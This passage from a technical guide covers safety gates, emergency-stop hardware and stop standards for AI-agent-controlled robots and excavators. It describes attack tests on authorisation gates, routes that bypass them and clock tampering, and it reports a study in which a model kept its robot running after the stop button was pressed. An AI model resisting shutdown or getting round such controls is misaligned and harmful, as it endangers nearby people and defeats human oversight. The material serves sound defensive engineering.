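A hash depends on the exact characters, so the software has to write the same command the same way every time. *A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation* (Das, 2026), a draft on industrial control, notes that 1.5 bar and 150 kilopascals are the same pressure but would produce different hashes. The software should convert values to a standard unit before hashing them. Otherwise, the gate will reject legitimate commands, and operators will be tempted to switch it off.

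A drone simulation shows the danger of a reusable permission. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, kept a supervisor's authorisation valid for 15 seconds, and each new sighting of an intruder in that time could release another mission. As the intruder moved, the software sent two drones after it, one after the other, and they collided. The developers fixed the fault by assigning each target only once. A lease that the gate cancels on first use wouldn't have released the second mission.

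An expiry time that is too short can shut out a careful approver, while one that is too long lets the machine act on outdated evidence. In the same simulation, missions went ahead when the supervisor answered immediately or after 5 or 10 seconds, but never after 20 seconds, because the evidence for the threat had expired by then. The expiry time should be counted from the oldest piece of evidence. In the drone simulation, when the software combined camera evidence that was already about 2 seconds old with other readings, it gave that evidence a fresh 10 seconds of validity, a flaw that Borghoff and colleagues acknowledge.

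### The recheck at dispatch

Dispatch is the moment when the gate releases the motion to the machine's controller. In the excavator study, this happens about a second after the checks, while the machine holds a full bucket. The gate then does the following:

1. It verifies the lease's authentication code, its expiry time and that nobody has used it before.
2. It compares the hashes in the lease with the action, motion, starting record and current mission contract.
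3. It checks again that the operator's permission covers the action and is still in force.
4. It measures the joints and compares them with the start of the approved motion.
5. It cancels the lease, writes a log entry and releases the motion.

The gate locks the permission records during these steps, so a withdrawal takes effect either before the check or after dispatch. In the first case the gate refuses the motion, and in the second the runtime monitor has to stop it. Without the lock, the operator could withdraw permission just after step 3 and the motion would still start.

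Cancelling the lease before the motion starts prevents a second use, but a crash between these steps leaves the outcome unclear. Das (2026) points out this gap in his own software in *Computation Is Not Authority*. If the workshop's gate restarts and finds a cancelled lease for box 14, the robot may or may not have cut the strap. The gate should request a new picture and a new approval, and never just repeat the command.

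The joint comparison needs a tolerance because a heavy machine doesn't hold perfectly still. Joint positions had changed in all 52 delayed dispatches in the loaded excavator tests, by up to 0.0033 radians, or about 0.2 degrees. A gate that required an identical state would have refused every one. Heydari Shahna and colleagues calculate the tolerance ρ as

ρ = m − vΔt/2

Here m is the smallest margin, expressed as a joint angle, between the sampled motion and any limit of a joint or cylinder, v is the fastest joint speed, and Δt is the longest time between samples. The subtraction accounts for movement between samples, like the margin for simulated collisions described earlier. If m is 0.12 radians, v is 0.4 radians per second and Δt is 0.05 seconds, the tolerance is 0.11 radians. If the result is negative, the tolerance is zero. For the excavator's motions, the tolerance was 0.096 to 0.115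 radians, roughly 30 times the largest drift.

This tolerance keeps the machine within its own limits but doesn't protect the things around it. With the blade 80 centimetres from the shoulder joint, an error of 0.1 radians moves it 8 centimetres, far enough to hit a different strap or a hand. The workshop robot needs a much smaller tolerance, based on the distance to the nearest thing it must not touch. If that distance is 2 centimetres, the tolerance for the shoulder is at most 0.025 radians, and errors in the other joints reduce it further. The excavator's gate also rechecked only one thing about its surroundings, whether the operator had closed the site. A packer's hand on the box doesn't change the robot's joint angles, so the workshop's gate still needs the last-moment scene check described earlier.

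To test the gate, the researchers sent it 552 attack cases and 120 legitimate ones, and repeated the test with simpler gates.

| Gate | Unauthorised dispatches |
|---|---|
| No checks | 504 |
| Physical limits only | 504 |
| Mission limits, with or without physical limits | 240 |
| Full checks at approval, but only the lease's authenticity, expiry and single use at dispatch | 120 |
| Full checks at dispatch, exactly unchanged state required | 0 |
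| Full checks at dispatch, with a tolerance | 0 |

The gate with a tolerance also accepted all 120 legitimate cases. The gate that required an unchanged state refused 24 of them because the tip of the tool had moved 4 millimetres, within the 10 millimetres allowed in this test. The gate that ran full checks only at approval let through 120 attacks, which relied on later changes such as a withdrawn permission or a substituted target. Without the lease's link to the exact motion, 48 attacks got through again, and without its check for withdrawal, another 48 did.

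The zero is less impressive than it looks, since 48 of the 552 attacks could not have caused an unauthorised dispatch under any gate. The rest are variations on a few attack types that the researchers chose, so the result doesn't show how often a new kind of attack would succeed. Their test with an automated attacker is stronger evidence than this fixed list. The attacker saw each decision with its reasons and adjusted its next attempt. It defeated every other gate except the one requiring an unchanged state, but failed in all 5,120 attempts against the full method.

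### Withdrawing permission during the motion

After dispatch, the runtime monitor's 10-millisecond check covers the permission, the contract and the joints. If the contract has changed, or the joints stray from the approved motion by more than the tolerance, the monitor ends the authorisation and requests a stop, as it does when permission is withdrawn. *NavGPT-3* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a navigation system. Its safety monitor can take away control of the motion without waiting for the language model, which needs 3 to 19 seconds per decision.

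The machine still needs a safe way to stop, as does a robot holding a box when its agent is demoted. *ARC-2* (2026) gives the example of a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair, where a sudden halt could itself cause harm. The excavator has to stop a swinging arm with more than a tonne of soil in the bucket.

The simplest response is to command the joints to hold their present position. Heydari Shahna and colleagues plan a stopping motion instead. For each joint, software fits a curve that starts with the present position, speed and acceleration and ends at rest. It tries a stop lasting half a second, then longer ones up to 8 seconds, and uses the first that stays within limits on position, acceleration and oil flow. It also curls the bucket back so that less soil falls out. In the tests it always found a suitable stop, but a builder needs another fallback in case it doesn't.

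The researchers closed the dumping site at ten moments after dispatch, in four digging conditions. If the site closed before dumping began, both the freeze and the planned stop kept all soil out of it. The table gives the largest values from the simulations. The soil figures are for closures during dumping, and the others are for closures during the swing.

| Response | Soil in closed site | Peak swing torque, share of nominal limit | Time to settle | Swing back |
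|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1.23 m³ | – | – | – |
| Freeze | 0.24 m³ | 102% | 6.3 s | 24.9° |
| Planned stop without curling the bucket | 0.51 m³ | – | – | – |
| Planned stop with curling | 0.33 m³ | 74% | 2.1 s | 0.05° |

The planned stop therefore cut the spill by almost three-quarters. At most 0.12 cubic metres left the bucket during the stop itself, so in the worst run most of the 0.33 cubic metres spilled was already falling when the stop began, and by then no monitor could have prevented it. Freezing spilled even less but strained the machine, which swung back by almost 25 degrees and ran its drive at the limit for up to 3.2 seconds. Since freezing helped during dumping and caused strain during the swing, a builder might freeze when the machine is dumping and use a planned stop when it is swinging. None of the gates in the study did this.

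A planned stop is gentle partly because it takes a long time. The excavator swung up to 33 degrees further before it came to rest, which would move a bucket 8 metres from the pivot about 4.6 metres. That is acceptable for keeping soil out of a closed site but far too slow if a person is standing in the way. Protecting a person requires a faster stop that doesn't depend on this software.

The simulation also left out a delay. The monitor's check took about 0.1 milliseconds, but computing the stop took a median of 142 milliseconds, during which the researchers paused the simulated machine. A real excavator would keep swinging, so the stop would start from a position the excavator had already left. During the same delay, the workshop robot's tool would travel 14 centimetres at 1 metre per second. Faster code would help, and a builder could also compute the next stop in advance so that one is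 always ready.

When the site reopened, the old lease stayed invalid. The system generated a new motion from rest and needed a new lease for it. All 96 runs with a monitor recovered this way. Zhou and colleagues likewise require fresh information and a new authorisation before the robot resumes, so that an outdated event can't reactivate an old command.

A stop should need no lease, just as it needs no minimum tier or confirmation. Morrison and Whiteside (2026), in *Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions*, propose that a named person sign a hash of each consequential industrial command, with each signature valid only once, but they forbid applying this check to safety functions. They criticise another draft for rejecting safety-critical commands from agents with too little trust, since a failure of the identity system could then disable the protection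 when a plant needs it.

### Other routes to the actuators

The excavator study's guarantee assumes that every command passes through the gate. It also assumes that the sensors, the clock and the program generating the motion are trustworthy. The first assumption is probably the hardest to meet in a real installation.

Borghoff and colleagues simulated drones that each had a safety program able to veto dangerous commands. At first, the steering program was responsible for enforcing the veto. When the researchers tampered with the steering program, it bypassed the veto and flew the drone into a building at 4.94 metres per second in all ten runs. They then placed a separate gate between the steering program and the autopilot. With the same safety program and limits, the drone stopped almost 6 metres from the building in all ten runs. Ten runs are too few to establish a low failure rate, but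 the contrast shows that a program must not be responsible for enforcing decisions about its own commands.

Many machines also accept commands that don't pass through the gate. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) warns that programs with a direct connection to an instrument's control system bypass a gate placed in front of the agent. It recommends putting the lock in the control layer that all programs share, or in the device's firmware. Das gives the example of Modbus, an old industrial protocol that writes raw values to a device. If its network port stays open beside the gate, anyone on that network can move the same valve without a lease. *From bits to atoms* (2026) describes an attack that even a perfect gate can't prevent, in which devices attached to a servomotor's communication line change commands after every check.

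For the workshop robot, the list of routes might include the handheld control unit, a maintenance laptop and the manufacturer's remote service. The builder should try to move the arm through each one without a lease. Some routes have to keep working without one, since a technician must be able to move a jammed arm. A key switch can disconnect the agent while the technician uses such a route.

The clock needs protection too, because a lease can't expire if the clock stops. Borghoff and colleagues froze the safety program's clock at a plausible value and then cut off its sensor data. In all ten runs, the program failed to detect that the readings were out of date and kept accepting them as valid. With the clock stuck at zero, it rejected every command and grounded a healthy drone. They recommend a timer on the safety board itself, which the rest of the system can't alter.

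### Proposals for a gate in hardware

If a gate runs as software, an attacker who takes over its computer can defeat it. Several 2026 proposals would therefore move the gate into hardware, but their evidence so far is limited to software tests, simulations and plans.

Das proposes that protected hardware recheck a single-use permission immediately before an action takes effect. His test program, written in ordinary Python, passed all 58 of its tests and took a median of 0.39 milliseconds per command. Das states that the program is not a hardware security boundary and that its speed doesn't apply to one. He is an independent inventor with pending patents on related ideas, and the draft includes no tests by anyone else.

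*Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes putting the checks on authorisation and expiry in a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. Such a chip responds with predictable timing and could compare identifiers and times without interpreting the task. The paper presents only an architecture, with no complete prototype or measurements, and leaves open how to change the rules during a mission without losing the guarantees.

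An older part of the same research programme uses simpler hardware. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (2026) describes analogue circuits between a vehicle's controller and its motors that block or limit dangerous commands. These circuits enforce physical limits, such as distance or tilt, but can't check whether anyone approved the motion. The drone simulation tested their logic in software, on the same computer as everything else. Borghoff and colleagues state that testing whether the circuits would survive an attack on that computer requires separate hardware.

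Robotics 24/7's *Wilder X unveils a proposed machine-side governance boundary for physical AI* (2026) reports a start-up's plan for a system closer to an industrial robot. If the authority or evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, an external device would withhold the signal that lets an arm move. Wilder X says its records are engineering plans, not proof of a working prototype. It was still looking for partners and investors for a first test on a low-voltage arm behind guards.

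Per-command authorisation already runs on real equipment, but as software. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes an agent that operates a trapped-ion apparatus, a physics experiment that holds charged atoms in place with electric fields. Each of the agent's calls needs its own authorisation token, and scripts first run in a simulation that checks the resulting hardware signals against fixed bounds. The agent connects only to this gate, not directly to the apparatus. A robot builder can copy that arrangement today by running the gate on a small separate computer that has the only connection to the motor controller. An attacker who takes over the agent's computer would then still have to break into the gate's computer.

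## Building an emergency stop that does not depend on the agent

A gate that runs on its own computer is harder to attack, but it only decides which commands reach the machine. It can't help when a motor controller malfunctions during an approved motion, or when a packer sees a danger that no sensor has reported. A person triggers an emergency stop to avert harm, and the stop holds until someone deliberately resets it. It has to work in both cases, so it needs an independent stop circuit, meaning hardware that halts the machine without using the agent, its computer or its network.

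Agent protocols leave emergency-stop hardware to the builder. *SINT Protocol* says its gateway does not replace hardware emergency-stop controllers, and RCAN's *Safety Invariants* also puts them outside the protocol's scope.

### From the button to standstill

The current standard for emergency stops on machinery is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). It requires that a single human action start the stop, and that the stop override all other functions in every operating mode. The design must also let people press the button without first weighing the consequences, because a worker who hesitates for fear of ruining a batch delays the stop.

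In the workshop robot, the signal goes through six stages:

1. **Button.** A packer hits the red button, which latches in the pressed position. The press pushes two pairs of contacts apart directly, so even contacts that have stuck together usually separate.
2. **Two channels.** Each pair of contacts belongs to its own loop of wire, which carries a small current while the robot may run. Opening either loop is enough to stop the robot.
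3. **Safety relay.** This device monitors both loops and switches off its outputs when either current stops. A machine with many buttons and scanners may use a safety controller instead, a small computer built for safety functions that runs a fixed program.
4. **Motor torque.** The relay's outputs hold open an input on the motor drive called "safe torque off". When they switch off, the drive can no longer feed the motor, whatever command it receives.
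5. **Brake.** A spring presses a brake onto each joint, and only an electric current holds it off. The relay cuts that current too.
6. **Reset.** Someone twists the button to release it. The robot stays still until a person gives a separate start command.

The relay also compares the two channels. If a contact in one channel fails to open, the other still stops the robot, but the relay detects the mismatch and will not reset until someone repairs the fault. Without this comparison, the first fault would stay hidden and a second would disable the stop. Many relays also send brief test pulses down each loop at different times to detect touching wires, which would carry a pulse from one loop into the other.

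Universal Robots, a maker of light industrial arms, uses a data link for part of the emergency stop path. According to its *Safety Functions Table*, electronics in the handheld control unit read the emergency stop button and report its state to the safety controller over a link rated for safety data. All joints then brake, and the controller removes power once it confirms they have stopped. An independent stop can therefore include electronics and data links as well as wires and relays, provided every part of the path meets the safety requirements.

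The reset needs to be designed as carefully as the stop. ISO 13850 requires that releasing the emergency stop button not start the machine. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, explains that a manual reset must depend on a change in the signal. A reset button taped down gives a constant signal, so it can't restart anything. The workshop's reset button should be out of the arm's reach, in a place where a person can see the whole area.

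The workshop robot's circuit cuts torque 20 milliseconds after the packer presses the button. At 1 metre per second, the tool moves 2 centimetres in that time and another 25 centimetres while braking at 2 m/s², for a total of 0.27 metres. If the packer needs a second to notice the danger and reach the button, the total rises to 1.27 metres. This delay is one reason ISO 13850 forbids using an emergency stop as a substitute for guards, scanners and other protective measures.

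### Why a lost signal has to stop the machine

The robot can run only while current flows through the two loops, so if a forklift cuts the cable, the robot stops. The button could instead be wired to send a current that stops the robot. This would work just as well when first installed, but a broken wire would go unnoticed until someone pressed the button in an emergency and the arm kept moving.

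Connections between machines should follow the same rule. On Universal Robots arms, two output signals to neighbouring equipment are high during normal operation and go low when the arm stops. A conveyor that runs only while both signals are high will also stop if the cable breaks.

A stop message sent by radio has the same weakness as the button wired the wrong way round. RCAN's *Quality of Service* acknowledges that under earlier drafts of its protocol, a congested Wi-Fi network could silently drop an emergency stop. The current version requires the robot to halt as soon as the message arrives and then send a receipt. If no receipt comes, the sender tries again, by default making four attempts over about 2.7 seconds before it declares a failure.

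RCAN then requires a local halt, but this protects people only if the robot itself detects the failure. A supervisor's tablet that has lost its connection can report that the message never arrived, but it cannot stop the arm. The usual solution is a heartbeat, a short "may run" message that the remote button sends many times a second. The robot stops when it no longer receives these messages.

Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes a software service for its Spot robot in which designated computers away from the robot have to keep checking in. These computers can make Spot cut motor power immediately, or first try to stop and sit down. Up to software version 3.2, Spot's motors would not power up without this service. Since version 3.3, operators can run the robot without it, so a builder who relies on these check-ins needs to check that the service is active.

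### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways of stopping. The current version is IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), and the seventh edition was still a draft in 2026. *Stop-categories (EN 60204)*, by the motor-drive maker Lenze, briefly defines the three ways of stopping.

| Stop category | What happens | Suitable for an emergency stop? |
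|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motor goes off at once, and the motor coasts or a brake stops it | Yes |
| 1 | The motor slows down under power, then the power goes off | Yes |
| 2 | The motor slows down under power, and the power stays on to hold the position | No |

Category 2 is unsuitable because a faulty drive that still has power could start moving again. The choice between 0 and 1 depends on the machine. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* (2024) recommends category 0 for a fire and category 1 for a mill that holds sheet metal under high tension, where cutting power abruptly would leave the tension in place and could break the sheet. Machines that fall or spill their load when power goes off need further measures.

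SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches the drive makers' terms "safe torque off" and "safe stop 1" to categories 0 and 1, respectively. In a category 1 stop, the ordinary drive usually does the braking, and that drive may be what has failed. An independent timer limits this risk by removing torque after a fixed time, whether or not the motor has slowed down.

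The workshop robot needs half a second to brake from 1 metre per second, so its builder might set the timer to 0.6 seconds. If the drive fails to respond to the brake command and keeps moving at the same speed, the tool travels 62 centimetres before the timer cuts the torque, and another 25 while the mechanical brakes stop it, for a total of 87 centimetres instead of 27. A safety function that monitors deceleration can cut the torque much sooner, because it detects that the motor isn't slowing down.

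This arrangement also allows gentle stops like the one planned for the excavator. Software can control how the machine stops, as long as separate hardware ends the motion on time.

Robots also need stops for less urgent situations. The current edition of ISO 10218-1, *Robotics* (2025), has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops. A safety sensor or limit triggers a protective stop automatically. Universal Robots uses category 2 for protective stops triggered by external sensors, and the arm can resume automatically or after a manual reset. A normal stop is for routine events such as the end of a shift.

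### Performance levels and the single-fault requirement

ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of safety functions by their average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure prevents a safety function from operating when required or makes it less likely to operate (BSI, 2023). Each performance level (PL), from a to e, covers a range of frequencies. The table uses the ranges from an online summary, *ISO 13849-1:2023*, and converts them into years of continuous operation.

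| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

These figures are averages over many machines, and no single robot will last 1,000 years. Universal Robots puts the rate of dangerous failures below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for each of its safety functions, which corresponds to level d. A fleet of 1,000 arms running day and night could therefore average up to 1.6 dangerous failures a year in any one of these functions. Such a failure injures nobody by itself, but it becomes serious if someone needs the stop before anyone has found the fault.

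The circuit needs a low failure rate, but it also has to behave well when a part does fail. ISO 13849-1 therefore sorts circuits into categories B, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are separate from stop categories 0, 1 and 2. In categories B and 1, one fault can disable the stop. Category 2 adds automatic tests, which according to DGUV must run either at least 100 times as often as people need the stop, or at the moment they need it and in time to prevent harm. Category 3 requires that no single fault can disable the stop. Category 4 also requires the stop to withstand a build-up of undetected faults.

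The failure frequencies of all parts in the chain add up. If a builder connects an external button and relay (0.5 × 10⁻⁷) and two contactors (heavy-duty switches, 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ together) to an arm with 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is still level d. One weak part can lower the level of the whole chain. In *New standards for industrial robots*, Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) describe a stop function that needs both a robot at level b and a gripper at level c. If the exact frequencies are unknown, the combination reaches only level b.

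The reliability required of a robot's safety functions depends partly on how hard the robot can hit someone. Under the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, a robot belongs to Class I if its moving parts weigh at most 10 kilograms, its tool can't exceed 250 millimetres per second and its force can't exceed 50 newtons. Its safety functions need only level b. All other robots are in Class II, for which Ferraro and colleagues list three options: level d with category 3, an equivalent grade from another standard that also tolerates one fault, or a failure frequency below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The last option also permits a category 2 circuit. The workshop robot is in Class II because its tool reaches 1 metre per second. A software speed limit would not change that, because the class depends on what the arm could do without such limits.

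IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that ISO 10218-2, which covers the finished installation, requires an emergency stop and sets its default at level c, compared with level d for a protective stop. The difference is reasonable if people rarely press the button but a scanner stops the robot many times a day. In the workshop, the button may be the only protection against a hazard that both the agent and the scanner have missed, such as the pipe strap, so level d is the better choice for both stops.

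These standards leave some gaps for robots with an agent. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 does not cover robots that the public can approach, or the hazards of driving an arm around on a mobile platform. The workshop robot's wheels therefore need a separate risk assessment. ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for software that uses AI, and leaves IT security to other documents. A builder who routes the emergency stop through a language model has no accepted way to calculate the stop's performance level.

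### The case for separation

The simplest argument for an independent circuit is delay. The table shows how far the workshop robot's tool travels if nothing else stops it.

| What stops the robot | Delay | Distance at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Independent circuit | 20 ms | 0.27 m |
| Remote model | 2 s | 2.25 m |
| Software shutdown that uses all of a 5 s limit | 5 s | 5.25 m |
| Timer that waits 10 s for a sign of life | 10 s | 10.25 m |

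The last two delays come from real software. Beam Bots, a framework for programming robots, allows each hardware component 5 seconds to shut down. If one fails or takes longer, the robot enters an error state and does not count as safely disarmed. The timer in RCAN's *Safety Conformance* stops the robot if the AI model has not signaled that it is still running within a set time, 10 seconds by default. This is a reasonable way to handle a crashed planner, but it does not protect a person near the arm.

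RCAN's recommended settings also stop the robot automatically when an obstacle comes within 0.3 metres, and they cap its speed at 1 metre per second. At that speed, a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 metres to stop, which leaves 5 centimetres, or 50 milliseconds of travel, to cover all delays in the system. This leaves no allowance for the movement of a person walking towards the robot.

Delay rules out the remote model, but not all software. A short program on the robot's own computer could react within a few milliseconds and stop the tool in about the same distance as the relay. But it fails when the computer fails, which is often just when someone needs it. Suppose people press the button ten times a year, and three of those times the robot is misbehaving because its computer has frozen. A stop that runs on that computer will fail all three times, however good its code is.

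Shared causes also reduce the benefit of a second channel. Suppose each of two channels fails on one in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which someone needs the stop. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million demands. But if a share β of each channel's failures has a cause that disables both, the probability that both fail is

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

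where p is the failure probability of one channel. The first term covers the shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail, per million demands |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 10% | 101 |

With a shared portion of only 5%, the pair is about 51 times less reliable than the simple multiplication suggests. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would lower that figure only to 50, while halving the shared portion would lower it to about 26. Builders therefore gain more by making the channels different, for example by using parts from different manufacturers and running cables along different routes.

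RCAN's *SIL / PLe Safety Integrity Declarations* applies this reasoning to its own software stop. The software stop may count as a supplement to a hardware stop only if the two share no software modules, power supply or input and output wiring, and if engineers have assessed the remaining common causes of failure. It must never be the only protective measure for hazards that require performance level d or e.

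The Therac-25 accidents show what can happen when software replaces independent hardware. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, treated patients with either an electron beam or X-rays, which it produced with a much stronger beam. A turntable had to move the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of its software. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection.

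Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) describes how the Therac-25 gave six patients massive radiation overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of them died as a result. In one case in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within 8 seconds, while the machine was still adjusting its magnets. The software did not register the correction, and the machine fired a dangerously strong beam. It then paused with the message "Malfunction 54". The operator resumed treatment by pressing a single key, and the beam hit the patient again.

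The Therac-20's software contained the same kind of error as the Therac-25's, but its hardware protection intervened, so the error blew fuses without harming patients. A clean safety record can therefore be misleading, because the hardware may have done more to prevent harm than the software that a manufacturer wants to rely on. Therac-25 operators could resume treatment after a pause by pressing a single key, which shows why a reset has to be deliberate. The manufacturer later added a hardware circuit to the Therac-25 that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

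An AI agent might act to prevent its own shutdown, a possibility that the Therac-25 did not have. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a model acted to keep its robot running after someone had pressed the stop button in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Designers can guard against this without knowing why a model would do it, because a stop circuit that the model can't alter works the same way whatever the model does.

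### What a separate control plane may share

Engineers also call an independent stop circuit a separate control plane, because it controls the machine through a path that ordinary commands don't use. It differs from many of the "AI kill switches" that lawmakers have proposed. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes interventions ranging from blocking a network address to disconnecting a data centre, and notes that different incidents need different ones. Cutting off the workshop robot's model would prevent new plans, but the motion controller could still finish the trajectory it already had.

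The emergency stop does not have to be totally isolated from the agent. The agent needs to know that the robot has stopped, or it may keep sending commands and misinterpret the lack of movement.

| Connection or resource | May the agent's system share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Status signals from the stop circuit | Yes, in one direction only | The agent can adjust its plan |
| Stop requests to the circuit | Yes, if they can only cause a stop | They add a reason to stop and remove none |
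| Power supply | No | A voltage surge could damage both systems |
| Processor and software | No | A crash or a bad update could disable both |
| Network | No | Congestion or an attack could block the stop |
| Write access to safety settings | No | A changed limit could disable protection unnoticed |
| Reset | No | A person has to check that nobody is in danger |

The status signal should pass through a separate relay contact or an optical link, so that a fault on the agent's side can't feed a voltage back into the stop circuit. Builders can easily overlook write access that exists only for maintenance. If the agent can reach the laptop that a technician uses to set the robot's speed limits, it may be able to change those limits. The builder should keep that laptop off the agent's network and require a person at the machine to confirm each change.

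RCAN's rules contradict each other on how to clear a stop that occurs after the AI model goes silent. One requires an operator to clear it, but another on the same page has the robot wait until the model reconnects and sends the command to clear it. A builder should follow only the first. Remote resets are risky even when a person sends them, because someone may have stepped into the robot's path to see why it stopped. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires default limits on remote access so that it doesn't endanger people the remote user hasn't noticed.

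RCAN also calls for each robot to publish a description of its safety hardware. The sample description states that the robot has no physical emergency stop and no safety rating. From this, a buyer can see that the robot has no separate control plane, even if it follows many software rules.

### Stop requests from the agent

The agent may be the first to detect a hazard, for example when it recognises a hand behind the box. ISO reserves the term "emergency stop" for stops that a person triggers, but an agent's stop request should halt the robot just as reliably.

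RCAN's sample configuration blocks an agent's stop request if the model's confidence is below 0.50. According to a comment beside the setting, the threshold is low so that emergency actions are "always considered". RCAN already lets stop messages skip the normal queue and exempts them from its rules on clocks and proof of identity, so it would be consistent to exempt them from the confidence threshold too.

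A short calculation shows how far 0.50 is from a sensible value. Let p be the probability that the stop is needed, c the cost of an unnecessary stop and h the expected harm if the robot doesn't make a necessary one. Stopping is the better choice when ph is greater than (1 − p)c, which means when

p > c/(c + h)

A threshold of 0.50 is right only if an unnecessary stop is as bad as a missed one. In the workshop, an unnecessary stop wastes about five minutes of work, while a missed one may mean someone loses a finger. If losing a finger is treated as 10,000 times worse, the threshold is about 0.0001, and no model can estimate probabilities that small accurately. The gate should therefore stop the robot on every request. A model's uncertainty about whether a hand is under the blade is itself a reason to stop.

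A stop should not require a lease, trust tier or confirmation, because any of these may fail in the emergency that calls for the stop. RCAN's enforcement order begins with checks on the sender's token and role, so a builder who uses it needs to route stop requests around all of these checks.

Accepting every stop request from an agent lets a faulty or hijacked one halt production at any time. After several unexplained stops, the remedy is to withdraw the agent's authority to move the machine but keep obeying its requests to stop. The few machines that become more dangerous when they stop need a different safe state rather than a permission check on stop requests.

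The agent should be able to trigger an emergency stop but never to end one. RCAN's rule that the AI model can never alter the emergency stop's state is too broad if read literally, because it would also forbid the model from triggering a stop.

### Cost, nuisance stops and wireless robots

Small companies' main objection to separate hardware is its price. Many industrial arms already include an emergency stop, so the builder only has to connect it properly and prevent the agent from accessing it. Class I has lower requirements, so builders of weak, slow robots don't have to pay for two monitored channels. ISO 13850 exempts hand-held machines and any machine on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The cost therefore falls mainly on builders of machines that can seriously hurt someone.

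Cheaper electronics may also help with automatic protection. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype built from two inexpensive computer boards. Each board analyses the scene independently and can trigger a category 1 stop when a person enters a forbidden zone. The boards monitor each other, and if one fails, the other keeps protecting people while the first restarts. A language model helped to turn the text of a safety standard into rules, but it is not used while the robot runs.

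Huang and colleagues describe the prototype as a practical path towards category 3 and level d, which is not certification. Two boards of the same design can also share weaknesses. If both run the same recognition software and it fails to recognise a person in a reflective coat, neither board will stop the robot. Such a system can reduce the cost of a protective stop, but people still need an emergency stop button.

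Nuisance stops are a more serious objection, because workers who lose time to false alarms may bypass the protection. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise the motives for bypassing it. One way is to give people a better tool for routine interruptions. IBF Solutions explains that the normal stop in the new ISO 10218 standards should reduce misuse of the emergency stop. A protective stop that ends automatically when a packer leaves the area also saves a walk to the reset button. A collar around the emergency stop button prevents accidental presses, and dividing a production line into zones keeps one press from stopping machines that pose no danger. If false alarms persist, the builder should find the sensor or cable that causes them rather than simply make the circuit slower to react.

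A mobile robot can carry its whole stop circuit on board, with buttons on its body that work without radio, because it can't trail a cable to a button on the wall. A wireless button is then an additional input. It still needs a heartbeat, and the builder has to decide how many missed messages should stop the robot. Suppose the button sends a message every 50 milliseconds, and the network loses 1% of them at random.

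| Missed messages in a row before a stop | Added delay | Stopping distance at 1 m/s | False stops per 8-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 s | 0.37 m | 57 |
| 3 | 0.15 s | 0.42 m | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 s | 0.47 m | 0.006 |

Waiting for four missed messages instead of two adds 10 centimetres to the stopping distance and reduces false stops from 57 per shift to about one in 175 shifts. Real networks cause more false stops than this, because interference tends to block many messages in a row. The builder should measure message losses where the robot will operate. If they are too frequent, a dedicated radio channel or a slower robot is safer than a longer timeout.

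If a wireless handset has a flat battery or is in the wrong building, its red button still looks as if it works, and someone might run to it instead of the button on the robot. A handset should therefore show clearly whether it is connected, and workers should store inactive ones out of sight.

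## When cutting power creates a new danger

The workshop robot can lose all power and stay where it is, because it stands on wheels and springs clamp its joints. But a two-legged robot falls over, a drone drops to the ground, and a chemical reactor may overheat when its cooling pump stops. Whether a stop is safe depends on the state it leaves the machine in. The builder therefore has to identify a safe state, in which the machine can remain without hurting anyone, and work out how long the machine takes to reach it and which parts need power until then.

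### Safe states for four machines

The times in this table are illustrative.

| Machine | If power goes off at once | Safe state | Time to reach it | What must stay powered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | It falls in about a second | Sitting or kneeling, motors off | A few seconds | Leg motors, balance sensors and their controller |
| Drone at 50 m | It hits the ground in about 3 s | On clear ground, rotors still | 25 s | Rotors, flight controller and sensors |
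| Arm holding a load | The load may sag or drop | Load held or set down, brakes on | 0.1 s to brake, several seconds to set down | Gripper, and joint motors until the brakes hold |
| Arm pressing on a person | The brakes lock and the pressure stays | Person free | Under a second | Joint motors, long enough to back off |
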